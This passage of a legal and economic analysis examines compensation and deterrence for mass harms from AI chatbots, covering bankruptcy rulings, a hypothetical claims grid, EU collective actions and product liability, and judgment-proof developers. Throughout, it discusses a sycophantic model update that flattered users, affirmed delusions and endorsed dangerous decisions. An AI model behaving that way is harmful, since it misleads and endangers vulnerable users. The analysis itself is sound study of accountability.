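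Wealthy defendants have tried to get the benefits of bankruptcy without going bankrupt themselves. The Sackler family owned Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid OxyContin, and had taken about $11 billion out of the company. They offered up to $6 billion towards Purdue's bankruptcy plan in return for protection from all opioid lawsuits, including those of victims who had not agreed. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Bankruptcy Code does not allow such protection without the victims' consent. The dissenters feared that victims would lose the money, but the Sacklers then offered more. In November 2025 a judge approved a new plan worth about $7.4 billion, which releases the family only from the claims of those who consent.

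Johnson & Johnson instead tried to use bankruptcy to resolve tens of thousands of claims that its talcum powder caused cancer. In 2021 it moved the claims into a new subsidiary, which promptly filed for bankruptcy. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in January 2023 because the subsidiary was not in financial distress, since it could draw on about $61.5 billion of its parent's money. Another attempt failed that July. In March 2025 a Texas judge rejected a further plan, worth roughly $9 billion, partly because of problems with the claimants' votes and partly because it would have released too many other parties from liability. 3M had already failed in a similar attempt. A judge refused to extend the stay on lawsuits against its bankrupt subsidiary, Aearo, to 3M itself, and Aearo's case was dismissed two months before 3M settled.

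These rulings would matter in a case against an AI developer because its investors and partners may be richer than it is. If OpenAI went bankrupt, for example, its plan could not protect Microsoft or Sam Altman from plaintiffs who refused to release them. A company the size of Google would struggle to claim financial distress unless its loss was extraordinary. However, *Purdue* and the talc rulings don't increase an insolvent developer's assets, so if no rich partner shares the blame, the victims can only divide what the developer has left.

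### A payment grid for a faulty chatbot

Suppose a developer withdraws a faulty update after three weeks and agrees to pay $500 million. The parties reserve $75 million for injuries that come to light later and $25 million for running the fund, which leaves $400 million. To qualify, a claimant would need a log showing that the faulty version answered her, a transcript containing a listed type of harmful reply (such as agreement with a delusion), and proof of an injury or loss within 60 days of that reply. The numbers in the grid below are invented.

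| Tier | Further evidence | Points | Accepted claims | Payment each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Death certificate and a coroner's or doctor's findings | 1,000 | 200 | $250,000 |
| Hospital admission for psychosis, mania or self-harm | Discharge summary with the diagnosis | 300 | 2,000 | $75,000 |
| Other serious bodily injury after following advice | Hospital records, and proof of what the person took or stopped taking | 200 | 1,000 | $50,000 |
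| Outpatient treatment for new or worse mental illness | A clinician's notes from the time | 40 | 10,000 | $10,000 |
| Financial loss of at least $2,500 | Bank records of a transaction that the model had encouraged | 10 | 20,000 | $2,500 |

The accepted claims total 1.6 million points, so each point is worth $250. If another 10,000 people qualified for the outpatient tier, each point would fall to $200 and each bereaved family would receive $50,000 less. Outpatient treatment is common and the diagnosis is often uncertain, so that tier is the most likely to grow. A separate fund for each tier would protect the families, as the split between heart attacks and strokes did in the Vioxx settlement.

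This grid can make finer distinctions than Merck's because the transcript shows reviewers whether the model mentioned an idea once or urged it on a user for a week. Reviewers could award more points for worse replies. They would sometimes disagree about how bad a reply was, as OpenAI's clinicians did when they rated its models' answers, so two people would need to read each transcript, and the scores would need to be open to appeal.

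A claimant's previous illness is harder to score than smoking was in the Vioxx settlement, where the grid could reduce a smoker's points because doctors knew how much smoking raises the risk of a heart attack. An earlier episode of psychosis can weaken or strengthen a claim. Unless the developer's own data showed which effect was more common, the fairest course would probably be to ignore the old diagnosis and look at whether the claimant's condition changed after the faulty replies.

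Many victims would fall outside the grid. Some would have no log because they deleted their conversations, used the model through a deployer that kept no records, or ran a downloaded copy at home. The administrator could accept screenshots or a deployer's billing records instead, at some risk of fraud. The Dalkon Shield trust solved a similar problem by offering women $725 for little more than a sworn statement.

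Other claimants would have a transcript but no medical record. A man having a psychotic episode may avoid doctors and may not believe he is ill until long after the deadline. People without health insurance are less likely to have a clinician's notes. Anyone attacked by a deluded user would need that user's transcript, so the rules should let victims claim through someone else's account. The 60-day limit would exclude a user who broke down four months later, but the reserve could pay her if the administrator had discretion to admit late cases.

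Claimants also receive nothing under the grid for a ruined friendship, a lost job, or a loss of $300. For small financial losses, the developer could search its logs and offer affected users a credit without waiting for a claim. But it could not easily tell who had acted on the advice, and searching millions of private conversations would trouble many of the people the search was meant to help.

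## Collective claims in the European Union

A European who falls ill after using a faulty chatbot starts from a different position than an American. She cannot bring a class action herself in most member states, no civil jury will hear her case, and the losing side normally pays the winner's legal costs. Two directives determine much of what she can do. (A directive obliges member states to achieve a result and leaves them to write the national law.)

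*Directive (EU) 2020/1828*, usually called the Representative Actions Directive, requires every member state to have at least one procedure in which an approved body can sue a business on behalf of consumers. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, the new Product Liability Directive, sets out when the maker of a defective product must pay compensation, and it covers software from 9 December 2026.

### Who may sue, and for whom

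Only a qualified entity can bring a representative action under the first directive, which means a consumer organisation or public body approved by a member state. To sue in another member state, an organisation must be non-profit, solvent, and independent of businesses with a stake in the case. It must also publish its sources of funding and show 12 months of public work for consumers. Member states can set looser conditions for domestic actions and can approve a body for a single case. Victims' families who form an association after a failure may therefore be able to sue quickly at home, but not in another member state.

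The directive protects only consumers, which it defines as people acting outside their trade or profession. A woman who asks a chatbot about her own medicine is a consumer, but a nurse who asks about a patient's medicine is not. This distinction is hard to apply to a general-purpose model because many people use one account for both work and private life, so a court may have to examine the purpose of each conversation. According to the directive's introductory recitals, member states may extend their procedures to other disputes.

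### What the AI Act adds

A representative action must concern a breach of one of the laws listed in the directive's Annex I. The December 2024 version has 68 entries, including the laws on unfair commercial practices, data protection, product safety, digital content and online platforms. The first entry is the 1985 product liability directive. Under the new Product Liability Directive, references to the 1985 directive count as references to the new one, so qualified entities can enforce the new rules too.

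Article 110 of the AI Act, the EU's main statute on artificial intelligence, added the Act to the list. The European Commission's *Article 110* page reproduces the text, which inserts the Act as point 68, a number that the Digital Services Act already had. The duplicate number shouldn't affect anyone's rights. Article 110 has applied since 2 August 2026, along with much of the rest of the Act.

A consumer organisation can now ask a court to stop a breach of the AI Act that may harm consumers, even if no regulator has acted. For a sycophantic chatbot, the most relevant provision is probably the ban on "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. A developer would reply that any manipulation was not purposeful, because nobody intended the model to flatter people into danger. The duty to tell people they are talking to a machine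 is easier to enforce, but users can know this and still believe its answers.

Duties to manage risks and keep records would be more useful to victims, but under the Act these apply mainly to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A general chatbot usually falls outside that category. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the timetable in July 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the duties for the main group of high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027.

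The AI Act gives injured people no right to damages. The Representative Actions Directive doesn't create one either, because it offers only the remedies that other EU or national laws provide. An organisation that wants compensation for a breach of the AI Act therefore has to combine the breach with another claim, such as one for a defective product.

### Injunctions, compensation and costs

A qualified entity can seek an injunction, compensation or both. For an injunction, it doesn't need consumers' permission or proof that anyone suffered a loss or that the business was careless. A court can halt a practice provisionally while the case continues. It can also prohibit a practice that has already ended, for example when a developer has rolled back a faulty update but might repeat the mistake.

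Compensation is harder to arrange because someone must decide whose claims the action includes. The European Union let each member state choose between opt-in, where consumers must ask to join, and opt-out, where the action includes them unless they leave. Consumers who live in another member state must always opt in. Anyone who joins gives up the right to sue separately over the same matter. A court must review any settlement.

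The loser pays the winner's costs under each country's ordinary rules. Consumers don't pay unless their own misconduct caused the expense, though a member state may let the qualified entity charge them a modest entry fee. The entity therefore bears the risk of losing, unless an outside investor agrees to cover it in return for part of the award. Such funding is available only where national law allows it. A funder may not finance an action against its own competitor or steer the entity's decisions, and a court that suspects either can demand changes or reject the entity's standing. Member states must also take measures to stop costs from preventing actions, but they can choose among public money, lower court fees and other help.

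A court must be able to order the business to disclose documents once the organisation has produced what evidence it reasonably can. A final ruling in one member state that a practice was unlawful can serve as evidence in another, but it doesn't bind the court there. The directive also requires member states to suspend or interrupt time limits while an action is pending, so that consumers don't lose their claims through delay.

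### Dutch and German procedures

The Netherlands and Germany both allow collective claims for damages, but the two systems include very different numbers of people. The WAMCA, a Dutch statute in force since 2020, lets a foundation or association claim damages for a whole group. If several organisations have sued, the court appoints one to lead. Dutch residents in the group are then bound by the outcome unless they opt out, while people abroad normally have to opt in. The procedure isn't limited to consumers, so the nurse could be included.

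Germany introduced its redress action, the *Abhilfeklage*, in October 2023. Consumers must enter their claims in a public register no later than three weeks after the oral hearing ends. Small businesses count as consumers. At least 50 consumers must potentially be affected, and their claims must be essentially similar. If the organisation bringing the action wins, the court can set a total sum and appoint an administrator to distribute it. Germany also has an older model declaratory action, in which the court decides shared questions and consumers then settle or sue individually for payment.

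| | Netherlands | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | Included unless they opt out | Must register |
| People living abroad | Normally must opt in | Must register |
| Who can benefit | Anyone in the defined group | Consumers and small businesses |
| Outside funding | Allowed, subject to the court's review | Allowed if the funder gets no more than 10% of the award |
| Costs if the action fails | A fixed scale, usually well below the real cost | Statutory fees on a claim value capped at €300,000 |

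The Volkswagen diesel case shows how much a registration requirement can shrink a group of claimants. Volkswagen had installed the same emissions-cheating software in about 2.4 million cars in Germany. More than 400,000 owners, but fewer than one in five, registered for a model declaratory action by the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv). The parties settled in 2020, and Volkswagen paid about €750 million to about 240,000 owners. Many of the others had sued on their own, so some were still compensated, but a user with psychosis is less likely than a car owner to find a lawyer or notice a register.

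Even if a claim includes everyone, their injuries still differ. Three Dutch foundations sued TikTok in Amsterdam in 2021 over its use of personal data. In January 2024 the district court refused to hear their claims for non-material damage collectively because those claims depended too much on each person's circumstances. Other courts may disagree, but the same objection would apply more strongly to claims for psychosis. German courts could raise it under their requirement that claims be similar, so in both countries the shared questions about a model will be easier to try than the injuries.

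### What collective actions have achieved so far

Most European actions against technology companies concern data or prices. In March 2023 the Amsterdam district court ruled that Facebook had misused Dutch users' personal data for almost ten years. The foundation that brought the case had sued under the older Dutch rules, so it won a declaration but no damages. In another Dutch case, against Oracle and Salesforce, the district court rejected a foundation's claim in 2021 because clicks on a "support" button did not show that it represented internet users. An appeal court revived the claim in June 2024, after the parties had spent almost four years on whether the foundation could sue.

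In Germany, the consumer association vzbv brought a model declaratory action against Meta in December 2024 over a leak of Facebook users' data. A month earlier, the Federal Court of Justice had held that losing control of one's data is itself a form of damage, and suggested about €100 as reasonable compensation. In Ireland, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties brought the first action under the country's new representative procedure in May 2025, seeking an injunction rather than damages against Microsoft's advertising business.

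Consumer groups have already sued an AI developer. In May 2025 the consumer advice centre of North Rhine-Westphalia asked a Cologne appeal court to stop Meta from training its AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court refused a provisional order, finding after a brief review that Meta had a legitimate interest in the training and that users could object. SOMI, a Dutch foundation, made a similar application in Schleswig and lost in August because it had waited too long for the matter to be urgent. In February 2025 SOMI had also sued TikTok and X in Berlin, relying partly on the AI Act.

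As of early December 2026, no European representative action for injuries caused by a chatbot's replies appears to have produced an award. Member states don't have to send the Commission figures on completed actions until June 2027, so it is too early to judge the directive by its results. The Dutch cases suggest that victims of a faulty model should expect to spend years on preliminary questions.

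### Software as a product

Liability under the new Product Liability Directive is strict, so a claimant must prove only that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, notes that lawyers used to dispute whether software was a product. The new directive counts software as a product, and its recitals include AI systems and software that people use over the internet.

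It remains disputed whether the words an AI model produces count as a product. In the same recital, the European Union adds that information is not a product, giving the content of e-books as an example. The EU's Court of Justice had already held in *Krone* (2021) that wrong advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The Austrian newspaper had told readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction.

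A developer will compare its chatbot's replies to the horseradish column. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the newspaper printed a fixed text, while a model composes each reply as it runs. The recitals describe software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". They also say that a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harmful behaviour. This reasoning resembles the distinction in *Garcia* between an app and the ideas in it, but European claimants have an advantage because the legislature has already classed AI systems as products. The Court of Justice will still have to decide where to draw the line between information and a product.

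The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to private property, and the loss of private data. Personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health", which according to the recitals means certified harm that affects a person's general health and could require treatment. A diagnosed psychosis qualifies, but a week of distress without a diagnosis probably doesn't. The directive excludes pure economic loss, so a user who loses her savings because the model praised a hopeless business plan can't recover them under it. If the model made her psychotic and she then gave her savings away, the loss might count as a consequence of the illness.

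A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, or than the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including the foreseeable behaviour of groups such as children. A warning doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe, and the developer can't exclude its liability in the terms of use. A better later version doesn't by itself prove that the earlier one was defective, but a court may take into account a recall or similar safety measure, such as a rollback. The jury in an American federal case might never hear about the rollback.

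One recital could be particularly useful to claimants after a correlated failure because it allows a court to find a product defective without examining it, if the product belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. The idea comes from a 2015 case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, where testing each device would have meant removing it from the patient. Users of one model version have an even stronger argument than those patients because they all use the same weights. But the recital covers products that need to be especially safe, and a court might not put a general chatbot in that group.

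### Disclosure and presumptions

A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, including documents the developer must compile for the purpose. The judge must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting access to a hearing. In a sycophancy case, the claimant would probably first request the developer's pre-release tests and the logs of the claimant's conversations.

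The court must presume that the product was defective if the developer fails to disclose what the court has ordered, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. A chatbot that urges a child to kill himself might be a comparable malfunction, though ordinary flattery is much less obviously one. If a court accepted a chatbot's behavior as an obvious malfunction, European claimants would get from a statute roughly what Ramakrishnan wants American judges to create.

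Once a defect is established, the court must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect". In technically complex cases, if the claimant would face excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link even after disclosure, she need only show that it is likely, and the court will then presume it. The recitals mention machine learning as a possible source of such difficulty and say that she doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The developer can rebut each of these presumptions.

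A "likely" standard helps claimants more in Europe than it would under the American preponderance standard, because German judges normally require a degree of certainty that leaves no reasonable doubt in practice. The fallback helps a claimant who has good evidence of causation but can't explain what happened inside the model.

It helps less when many people would have fallen ill anyway. In the earlier example of the 6,000 psychosis admissions, there was only a 17% chance that the update caused any given patient's admission, which a court can hardly call likely. A patient might still invoke the presumption for typical damage, since psychosis is the kind of harm that a model that affirms delusions could cause. But the developer could answer that five in six of the patients would have been admitted without the update, and ask each patient for evidence that distinguishes her from the rest.

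### Defences and later updates

The most important defence for alignment failures is the development risk defence. A developer avoids liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the company's own staff knew. Researchers were publishing measurements of sycophancy well before April 2025, so a developer could not rely on this defence merely because it had not measured sycophancy itself. It would have a better chance with a new kind of failure.

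Member states can keep existing rules that deny the defence. Finland and Luxembourg, for example, have long held producers liable for undiscoverable defects. Member states can also introduce new rules of this kind, but only for specific categories of product and in the public interest. Two users injured by the same undiscoverable flaw may therefore have different rights if they live in different countries.

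A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. It loses this defence if the cause was a software update within its control, or the absence of an update needed for safety. A developer that hosts its own model keeps control for as long as it can update the model, so it can't use this defence if an update makes the model defective a year after launch. The position is less clear for downloadable weights, because the developer can offer a new version but can't make anyone install it.

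A deployer that substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control, and then supplies it, becomes liable as a manufacturer. Some fine-tuning would count as substantial modification. The deployer can defend itself by proving that the damage came from a part of the model that its modification did not affect. This is hard to prove for a neural network because fine-tuning can change behaviour in apparently unrelated areas. Where the developer and deployer are both liable for the same damage, a victim can claim full compensation from either.

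### Models released before 9 December 2026

The new rules cover only products first placed on the EU market, or first put into use there, after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", while the old directive covered products from before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap, and the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* lists the corrected date.

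The old law still applies to a model released in November 2026 even if the injury occurs in 2028, unless the model has become a new product in the meantime. The directive's recitals treat a product as new after a substantial modification, including one made by a software update or continuous learning. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk.

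| What the developer did | Law that probably applies |
|---|---|
| Released the model before 9 December 2026 and left it unchanged | Old directive |
| Released it before that date, then made a minor update | Old directive |
| Released it before that date, then substantially modified it | New directive |
| Released a new model on or after that date | New directive |

An update like OpenAI's of April 2025 would probably count as a substantial modification, since it made the model more likely to endorse dangerous decisions and OpenAI had not foreseen this. The articles restart the ten-year limit on claims after such a modification, but the statement that the product counts as new appears only in the recitals, which guide judges without binding them. A developer might also keep an update from counting as substantial by writing an initial risk assessment that covers almost any change in behaviour.

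Minor updates leave the worst gap. Under the old directive, a producer isn't liable for a defect that probably arose after it put the product into circulation, and there is no exception for updates. Suppose a developer releases a model in November 2026 and makes a small change in February 2027 that turns out to be harmful. The developer could argue that the change was too small to create a new product, so the old directive still applies, and that it isn't liable under that directive because the defect arose after the model's release.

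Users who first open an account after the deadline could also argue that the new law applies because the developer supplied the product to them after that date. Product law usually counts each item separately, so a kettle of an old design that reaches the market in 2027 falls under the new law. A hosted model has no separate items, because everyone sends messages to the same weights. The directive defines placing on the market as the first supply in the EU, which suggests that a new account does not bring an older model under the new law.

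The old law also allows member states to cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, a limit that seems designed for correlated failures. Germany set its cap at €85 million. If an old model injured 10,000 Germans and each lost €20,000, the claims would total €200 million, but each person would receive only €8,500 under the cap. Claimants could avoid the cap by proving negligence under ordinary tort law. The new directive forbids such caps, and *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a presentation by the German medical technology association BVMed, lists their removal among the reform's main changes.

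### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the new Product Liability Directive into national law. Hungary finished first, on 16 December 2025, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive*. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October 2026, and the government published it on 27 October. CMS's *Transposition Time* reports that the Netherlands chose to amend its Civil Code. Five days before the deadline, Januschewsky found that Austria had only a ministry's draft and that the government had not yet sent parliament a bill.

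Late transposition matters to victims because a private person can't enforce an untransposed directive directly against a company. Austrian judges would have to interpret their 1988 statute in line with the directive as far as the statute's wording allows. A victim who still lost might have a claim against the Austrian state, but that is a poor substitute for suing the developer.

The German chambers of commerce, DIHK, raised the opposite concern, telling the legislature that collective product claims, combined with outside funding and incomplete rules on proof, would put Germany at a disadvantage as a place to do business. Faegre Drinker reports a similar warning from the European Justice Forum, which represents companies and wants the Commission to explain how courts should apply the presumptions. Courts could differ over words such as "likely" and "excessive difficulties", and only the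 Court of Justice can settle their meaning.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have helped people whose losses the Product Liability Directive excludes. It would have applied to fault-based claims under national law, including claims for discrimination, and would have been added to Annex I. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

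The withdrawal is still controversial. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. That reply doesn't address the main complaint, because the AI Act doesn't compensate anyone. The interviews in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) raise another gap, which is harm that AI agents cause during testing, before release.

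### A flaw in five member states

Suppose an American developer releases a new model in March 2027 through a subsidiary in Ireland. The model encourages delusions, and 10,000 consumers in five countries develop a diagnosed illness as a result. Their losses average €20,000, so the total harm is €200 million.

A single action for all the claimants would be cheapest, but the choice of court is limited. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that uncertainty about jurisdiction and applicable law makes even simple cross-border AI harms hard to compensate. Within the EU, regulations resolve much of this uncertainty. A claimant can sue a company where it is based or where the damage occurred. Dutch courts can therefore hear the Dutch users' claims, and the Court of Justice confirmed in December 2025, in a case about Apple's App Store, that one Dutch court can hear a collective action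 for users across the country. But a German user who fell ill in Germany normally can't join the Dutch action just by opting in, because the Dutch court has no jurisdiction over her claim unless a defendant is based in the Netherlands.

Only the Irish courts could clearly hear all 10,000 claims against the subsidiary. However, Ireland requires consumers to opt in and generally prohibits investors from funding other people's lawsuits, so it is one of the hardest places to fund the case.

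The alternative is five separate actions. The table assumes that one in five victims registers where registration is required, roughly as in the Volkswagen case, and that nobody opts out elsewhere.

| | Victims | How they join | Represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 5,000 | Register | 1,000 |
| Netherlands | 2,000 | Automatically | 2,000 |
| Portugal | 1,500 | Automatically | 1,500 |
| Austria | 1,000 | Register | 200 |
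| Ireland | 500 | Register | 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 4,800 |

The five actions would represent people with €96 million of losses. If everyone had to register in Ireland instead, and one in five did, the figure would be €40 million. The €96 million is a maximum, because people who join automatically must still provide medical evidence before they can be paid.

The law of each victim's own country would normally apply. The EU regulation on non-contractual claims applies the law of the country where an injured user lives if the product was sold there. Dutch courts use an older Hague convention for product liability, which would usually lead to the same result. The five laws should be similar by then, since the directive forbids member states from being stricter or more lenient. They would still differ on compensation for pain and suffering, and Austrian users might have to rely on the 1988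 statute if their parliament had not implemented the directive.

Each user would have to prove a certified illness and show that the replies she received came from the faulty model. The organisations could share the work of proving the defect by requesting the developer's test results and running the same prompts many times. If a court accepted that the model was defective, it could then presume causation for users whose illness closely followed replies that affirmed their delusions. The developer would try to rebut the presumption for each user with her medical history. It could not escape liability by blaming the American parent company, because an importer is liable for a defective product from outside the EU.

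If one action failed, the organisation that brought it, not the consumers, would owe the developer's costs. In Germany, the cap on the claim value would limit the statutory fees to tens of thousands of euros. In Ireland, where a winner can recover much more of what its lawyers charged, the bill could ruin a small organisation. The other four actions could continue, since a defeat in one country doesn't bind users in another.

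### Weak funding against easier proof

Critics of the European system can point to the difficulty of funding these cases. Suppose the German action costs €3 million to prepare, mostly for experts on the model. The 1,000 registered users claim €20 million, and an investor may take at most 10%, or €2 million. That is less than the cost of preparation, so no investor would fund the action even if victory were certain. In the Dutch action, 2,000 users claim €40 million. If the court allows a 25% share, the investor receives €10 million for a win, so at the same €3 million cost it can expect to profit if the chance of winning is above 30%. Germany partly offsets its limit by giving public money to vzbv, but a publicly funded body has to choose among many possible cases.

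The awards are also limited to compensation. In the directive's recitals, the European Union advises member states to avoid punitive damages in representative actions to prevent abuse. An American jury can increase an award to punish a company, as the Los Angeles jury did when it doubled K.G.M.'s compensation, but a European court has no similar way to make up for victims who never registered. In the five-country example, the developer would therefore pay for less than half of the harm even if it lost every case.

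Easier proof narrows the gap. If the presumptions raised the chance of winning from 30% to 60%, the developer's expected payment on €96 million of claims would double, from about €29 million to about €58 million. Punitive damages equal to compensation would also double the expected payment, but the presumptions are a better way to do it because they compensate more of the people who were hurt. However, they do not help victims whom no organisation represents, and they do not apply to the person who lost €300 to bad financial advice.

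Injunctions are most useful against a flaw that persists. An organisation that finds a dangerous disposition through its own testing can sue before anyone falls ill, and a member state can fine a developer that ignores the order. After a failure like the April update, the developer would probably have restored the old version before a court could hold a hearing. An injunction also doesn't make the developer pay for harm it has already done. The ordinary level of sycophancy has lasted much longer, and developers have commercial reasons to keep it, so an order to change the model might cost a company more than a damages award. The organisation would first have to persuade a judge that flattery breaks one of the laws in Annex I, and the refusal in Cologne suggests that judges will be cautious about interrupting a developer's business with a provisional order.

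## Whether expected damages deter correlated failures

If courts rarely stop a developer in advance, the law's effect on safety depends mostly on what the developer expects to pay afterwards. A developer that cares only about money takes a precaution if it costs less than the damages it expects to avoid. It ignores harm that nobody makes it pay for, and it cannot pay more than it has. Its expected payment is therefore:

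expected payment = chance of failure × the smaller of claimed damages and available assets

Claimed damages here are the sums that victims both claim and win.

### When the developer declines a worthwhile precaution

Suppose that each injury from the hypothetical model with 10 million users costs the victim $10,000, and that the developer has $2 billion. In case A, where injuries are independent, about 10,000 people are hurt each year and claim $100 million, which the developer can pay. In case B, there is a 1% chance each year of a failure that injures a million people. They would claim $10 billion, but the developer could pay only $2 billion. The developer therefore expects to pay 0.01 × $2 billion, or $20 million a year, although the expected harm is still $100 million.

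Suppose the developer's engineers could remove the risk for $50 million a year. The developer would pay for this in case A, where it would save $100 million, but not in case B, where it would save only $20 million. In case B, the public therefore bears $100 million of expected harm that $50 million could have prevented.

A company that cannot pay the damages a court would award is judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) uses a model of accidents to study how such companies behave, and notes that the problem affects firms as well as individuals. The problem shrinks as the developer's assets grow. In case B, the $50 million precaution becomes worth buying once the developer has more than $5 billion, since 1% of $5 billion is $50 million. With $10 billion, the developer can pay every claim, so the cap has no effect.

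Some developers have passed that threshold. Meta agreed in August to pay about $18 billion over harm to young people and is still in business. But the threshold rises with the size of the failure. If the average injury cost $100,000, as a long hospital stay might, the claims in case B would reach $100 billion.

Many victims never claim, and the table shows how much this reduces the developer's expected payment each year.

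| | Every victim claims | Half claim | One in ten claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, assets of $2 billion | $100 million | $50 million | $10 million |
| Case B, assets of $2 billion | $20 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| Case B, assets of $5 billion | $50 million | $50 million | $10 million |
| Case B, assets of $10 billion or more | $100 million | $50 million | $10 million |

If half as many victims claim, the payment in case A halves. The developer with $2 billion in case B still pays all of it, because the remaining $5 billion in claims exceeds its assets. Its expected payment would fall only if fewer than 20% of victims claimed. Procedures that bring in more claimants, such as opt-out class actions, therefore do little to make a small developer guard against a disaster, though they may spread its $2 billion over more of the victims.

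If fewer than half of the victims claim, a developer's expected payment falls below $50 million and it declines the precaution, however large its assets are. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) criticises earlier economists for treating insolvency and victims' reluctance to sue as the same problem. The table supports this criticism, since a reform that solves one problem can leave the other untouched.

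### Precautions that make a failure smaller

Developers can often limit a failure more easily than they can prevent it, for instance by releasing each update to a small share of users first. Suppose a gradual release costs $10 million a year and would cut the number of victims in case B from a million to 300,000. Claims would fall from $10 billion to $3 billion, and the expected harm would fall by $70 million a year. The developer with $2 billion would save nothing, because claims of either size would bankrupt it.

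In a more extreme example from Ramakrishnan, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in property damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer has no financial reason to choose the safer release.

Negligence can deter better than strict liability because a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. Suppose $15 million of testing would halve the chance of failure in case B. Under strict liability, the developer would not test, because testing would save it only $10 million in expected damages. Under negligence, it would test if courts accepted the tests as reasonable care, because it would then save $20 million. But it would never spend more than $20 million to escape liability, so it would not buy the $50 million precaution under either rule.

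The same limit appears in Ramakrishnan's more detailed example, in which a developer with $5 billion could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and cuts the risk from 2% to 1%. An advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence liability gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced or the comprehensive programme.

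A developer that stops at the basic programme faces a total cost of $60 million: $10 million for the programme and $50 million in expected damages (1% of $5 billion). It would rather pay $50 million for the advanced programme if that protected it from liability. But it would not pay $200 million for the comprehensive programme, even though this would prevent a further $800 million of expected harm. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan dispute the usual view that negligence works better than strict liability when defendants are insolvent or victims do not bring claims.

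### Late payments and unproved claims

The formula also ignores the delay before a company pays damages. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) found that federal mass litigation over medical devices lasted about seven years on average. If a company requires a 10% annual return, $100 million due in seven years is worth about $51 million to it today. A precaution costing $60 million this year would no longer seem worthwhile, even in case A.

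AI models change much faster than courts resolve mass tort claims. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. By the time a jury decides whether one update was careless, the developer will have replaced the model several times, and the managers who approved the update may work somewhere else. The company still has to pay, but the people who chose to launch may face no consequences. The verdict also comes too late to help engineers choose tests for the next few models.

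Delay can also encourage a developer to gamble after a disaster with money that would otherwise go to the victims. Suppose the developer has $2 billion and expects to owe $10 billion when the litigation ends. It can spend everything on a rushed new model that has a 5% chance of making the company worth $20 billion and will otherwise leave it with nothing. On average, this bet turns $2 billion into $1 billion. The owners still benefit, because they would otherwise get nothing and now have a 5% chance of keeping $10 billion after paying the victims. The victims would have shared $2 billion and are left with a 5% chance of being paid in full, which is worth $500 million on average.

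Ramakrishnan warns that a developer in financial distress might gamble in this way by racing faster towards more powerful AI. But reckless conduct could turn the jury against the company, and its directors have their own money and reputations to protect. Financially sound developers also feel some pressure to race. An essay on Lawfare argues that frontier AI companies underinvest in safety partly because they are racing one another and partly because they are judgment-proof.

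Expected damages also exclude claims that victims cannot prove. In the earlier example of 6,000 psychosis admissions, no patient could prove causation, so the developer would owe nothing, whether it had $2 billion or $200 billion. Damages therefore only weakly deter flaws that make a common illness slightly more common, though they more strongly deter flaws that cause an unusual injury.

Victims struggle to trace a cyberattack to a model with published weights, so the law can give developers an incentive to publish them. Ramakrishnan points out that strict liability would leave this incentive in place, whereas under negligence a jury might consider the release itself careless.

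### When a safety test becomes evidence

Companies sometimes have reasons not to look for dangers in their own products. A test that reveals one can help a plaintiff prove that the product caused her injury. It can also show that the company knew of the risk, which may justify punitive damages. Ramakrishnan thinks this problem is worse for AI than for cars or chemicals, because federal regulators can require car and chemical makers to test their products or report dangers.

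If a test clearly shows that an update is dangerous, the developer can fix it and avoid the lawsuit. Ambiguous results can weaken the developer's defense if it launches the update anyway. OpenAI launched the April 2025 update even though some expert testers were uneasy about it, so it has a harder case to defend than if it had never asked them. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to consult fewer testers before its next launch.

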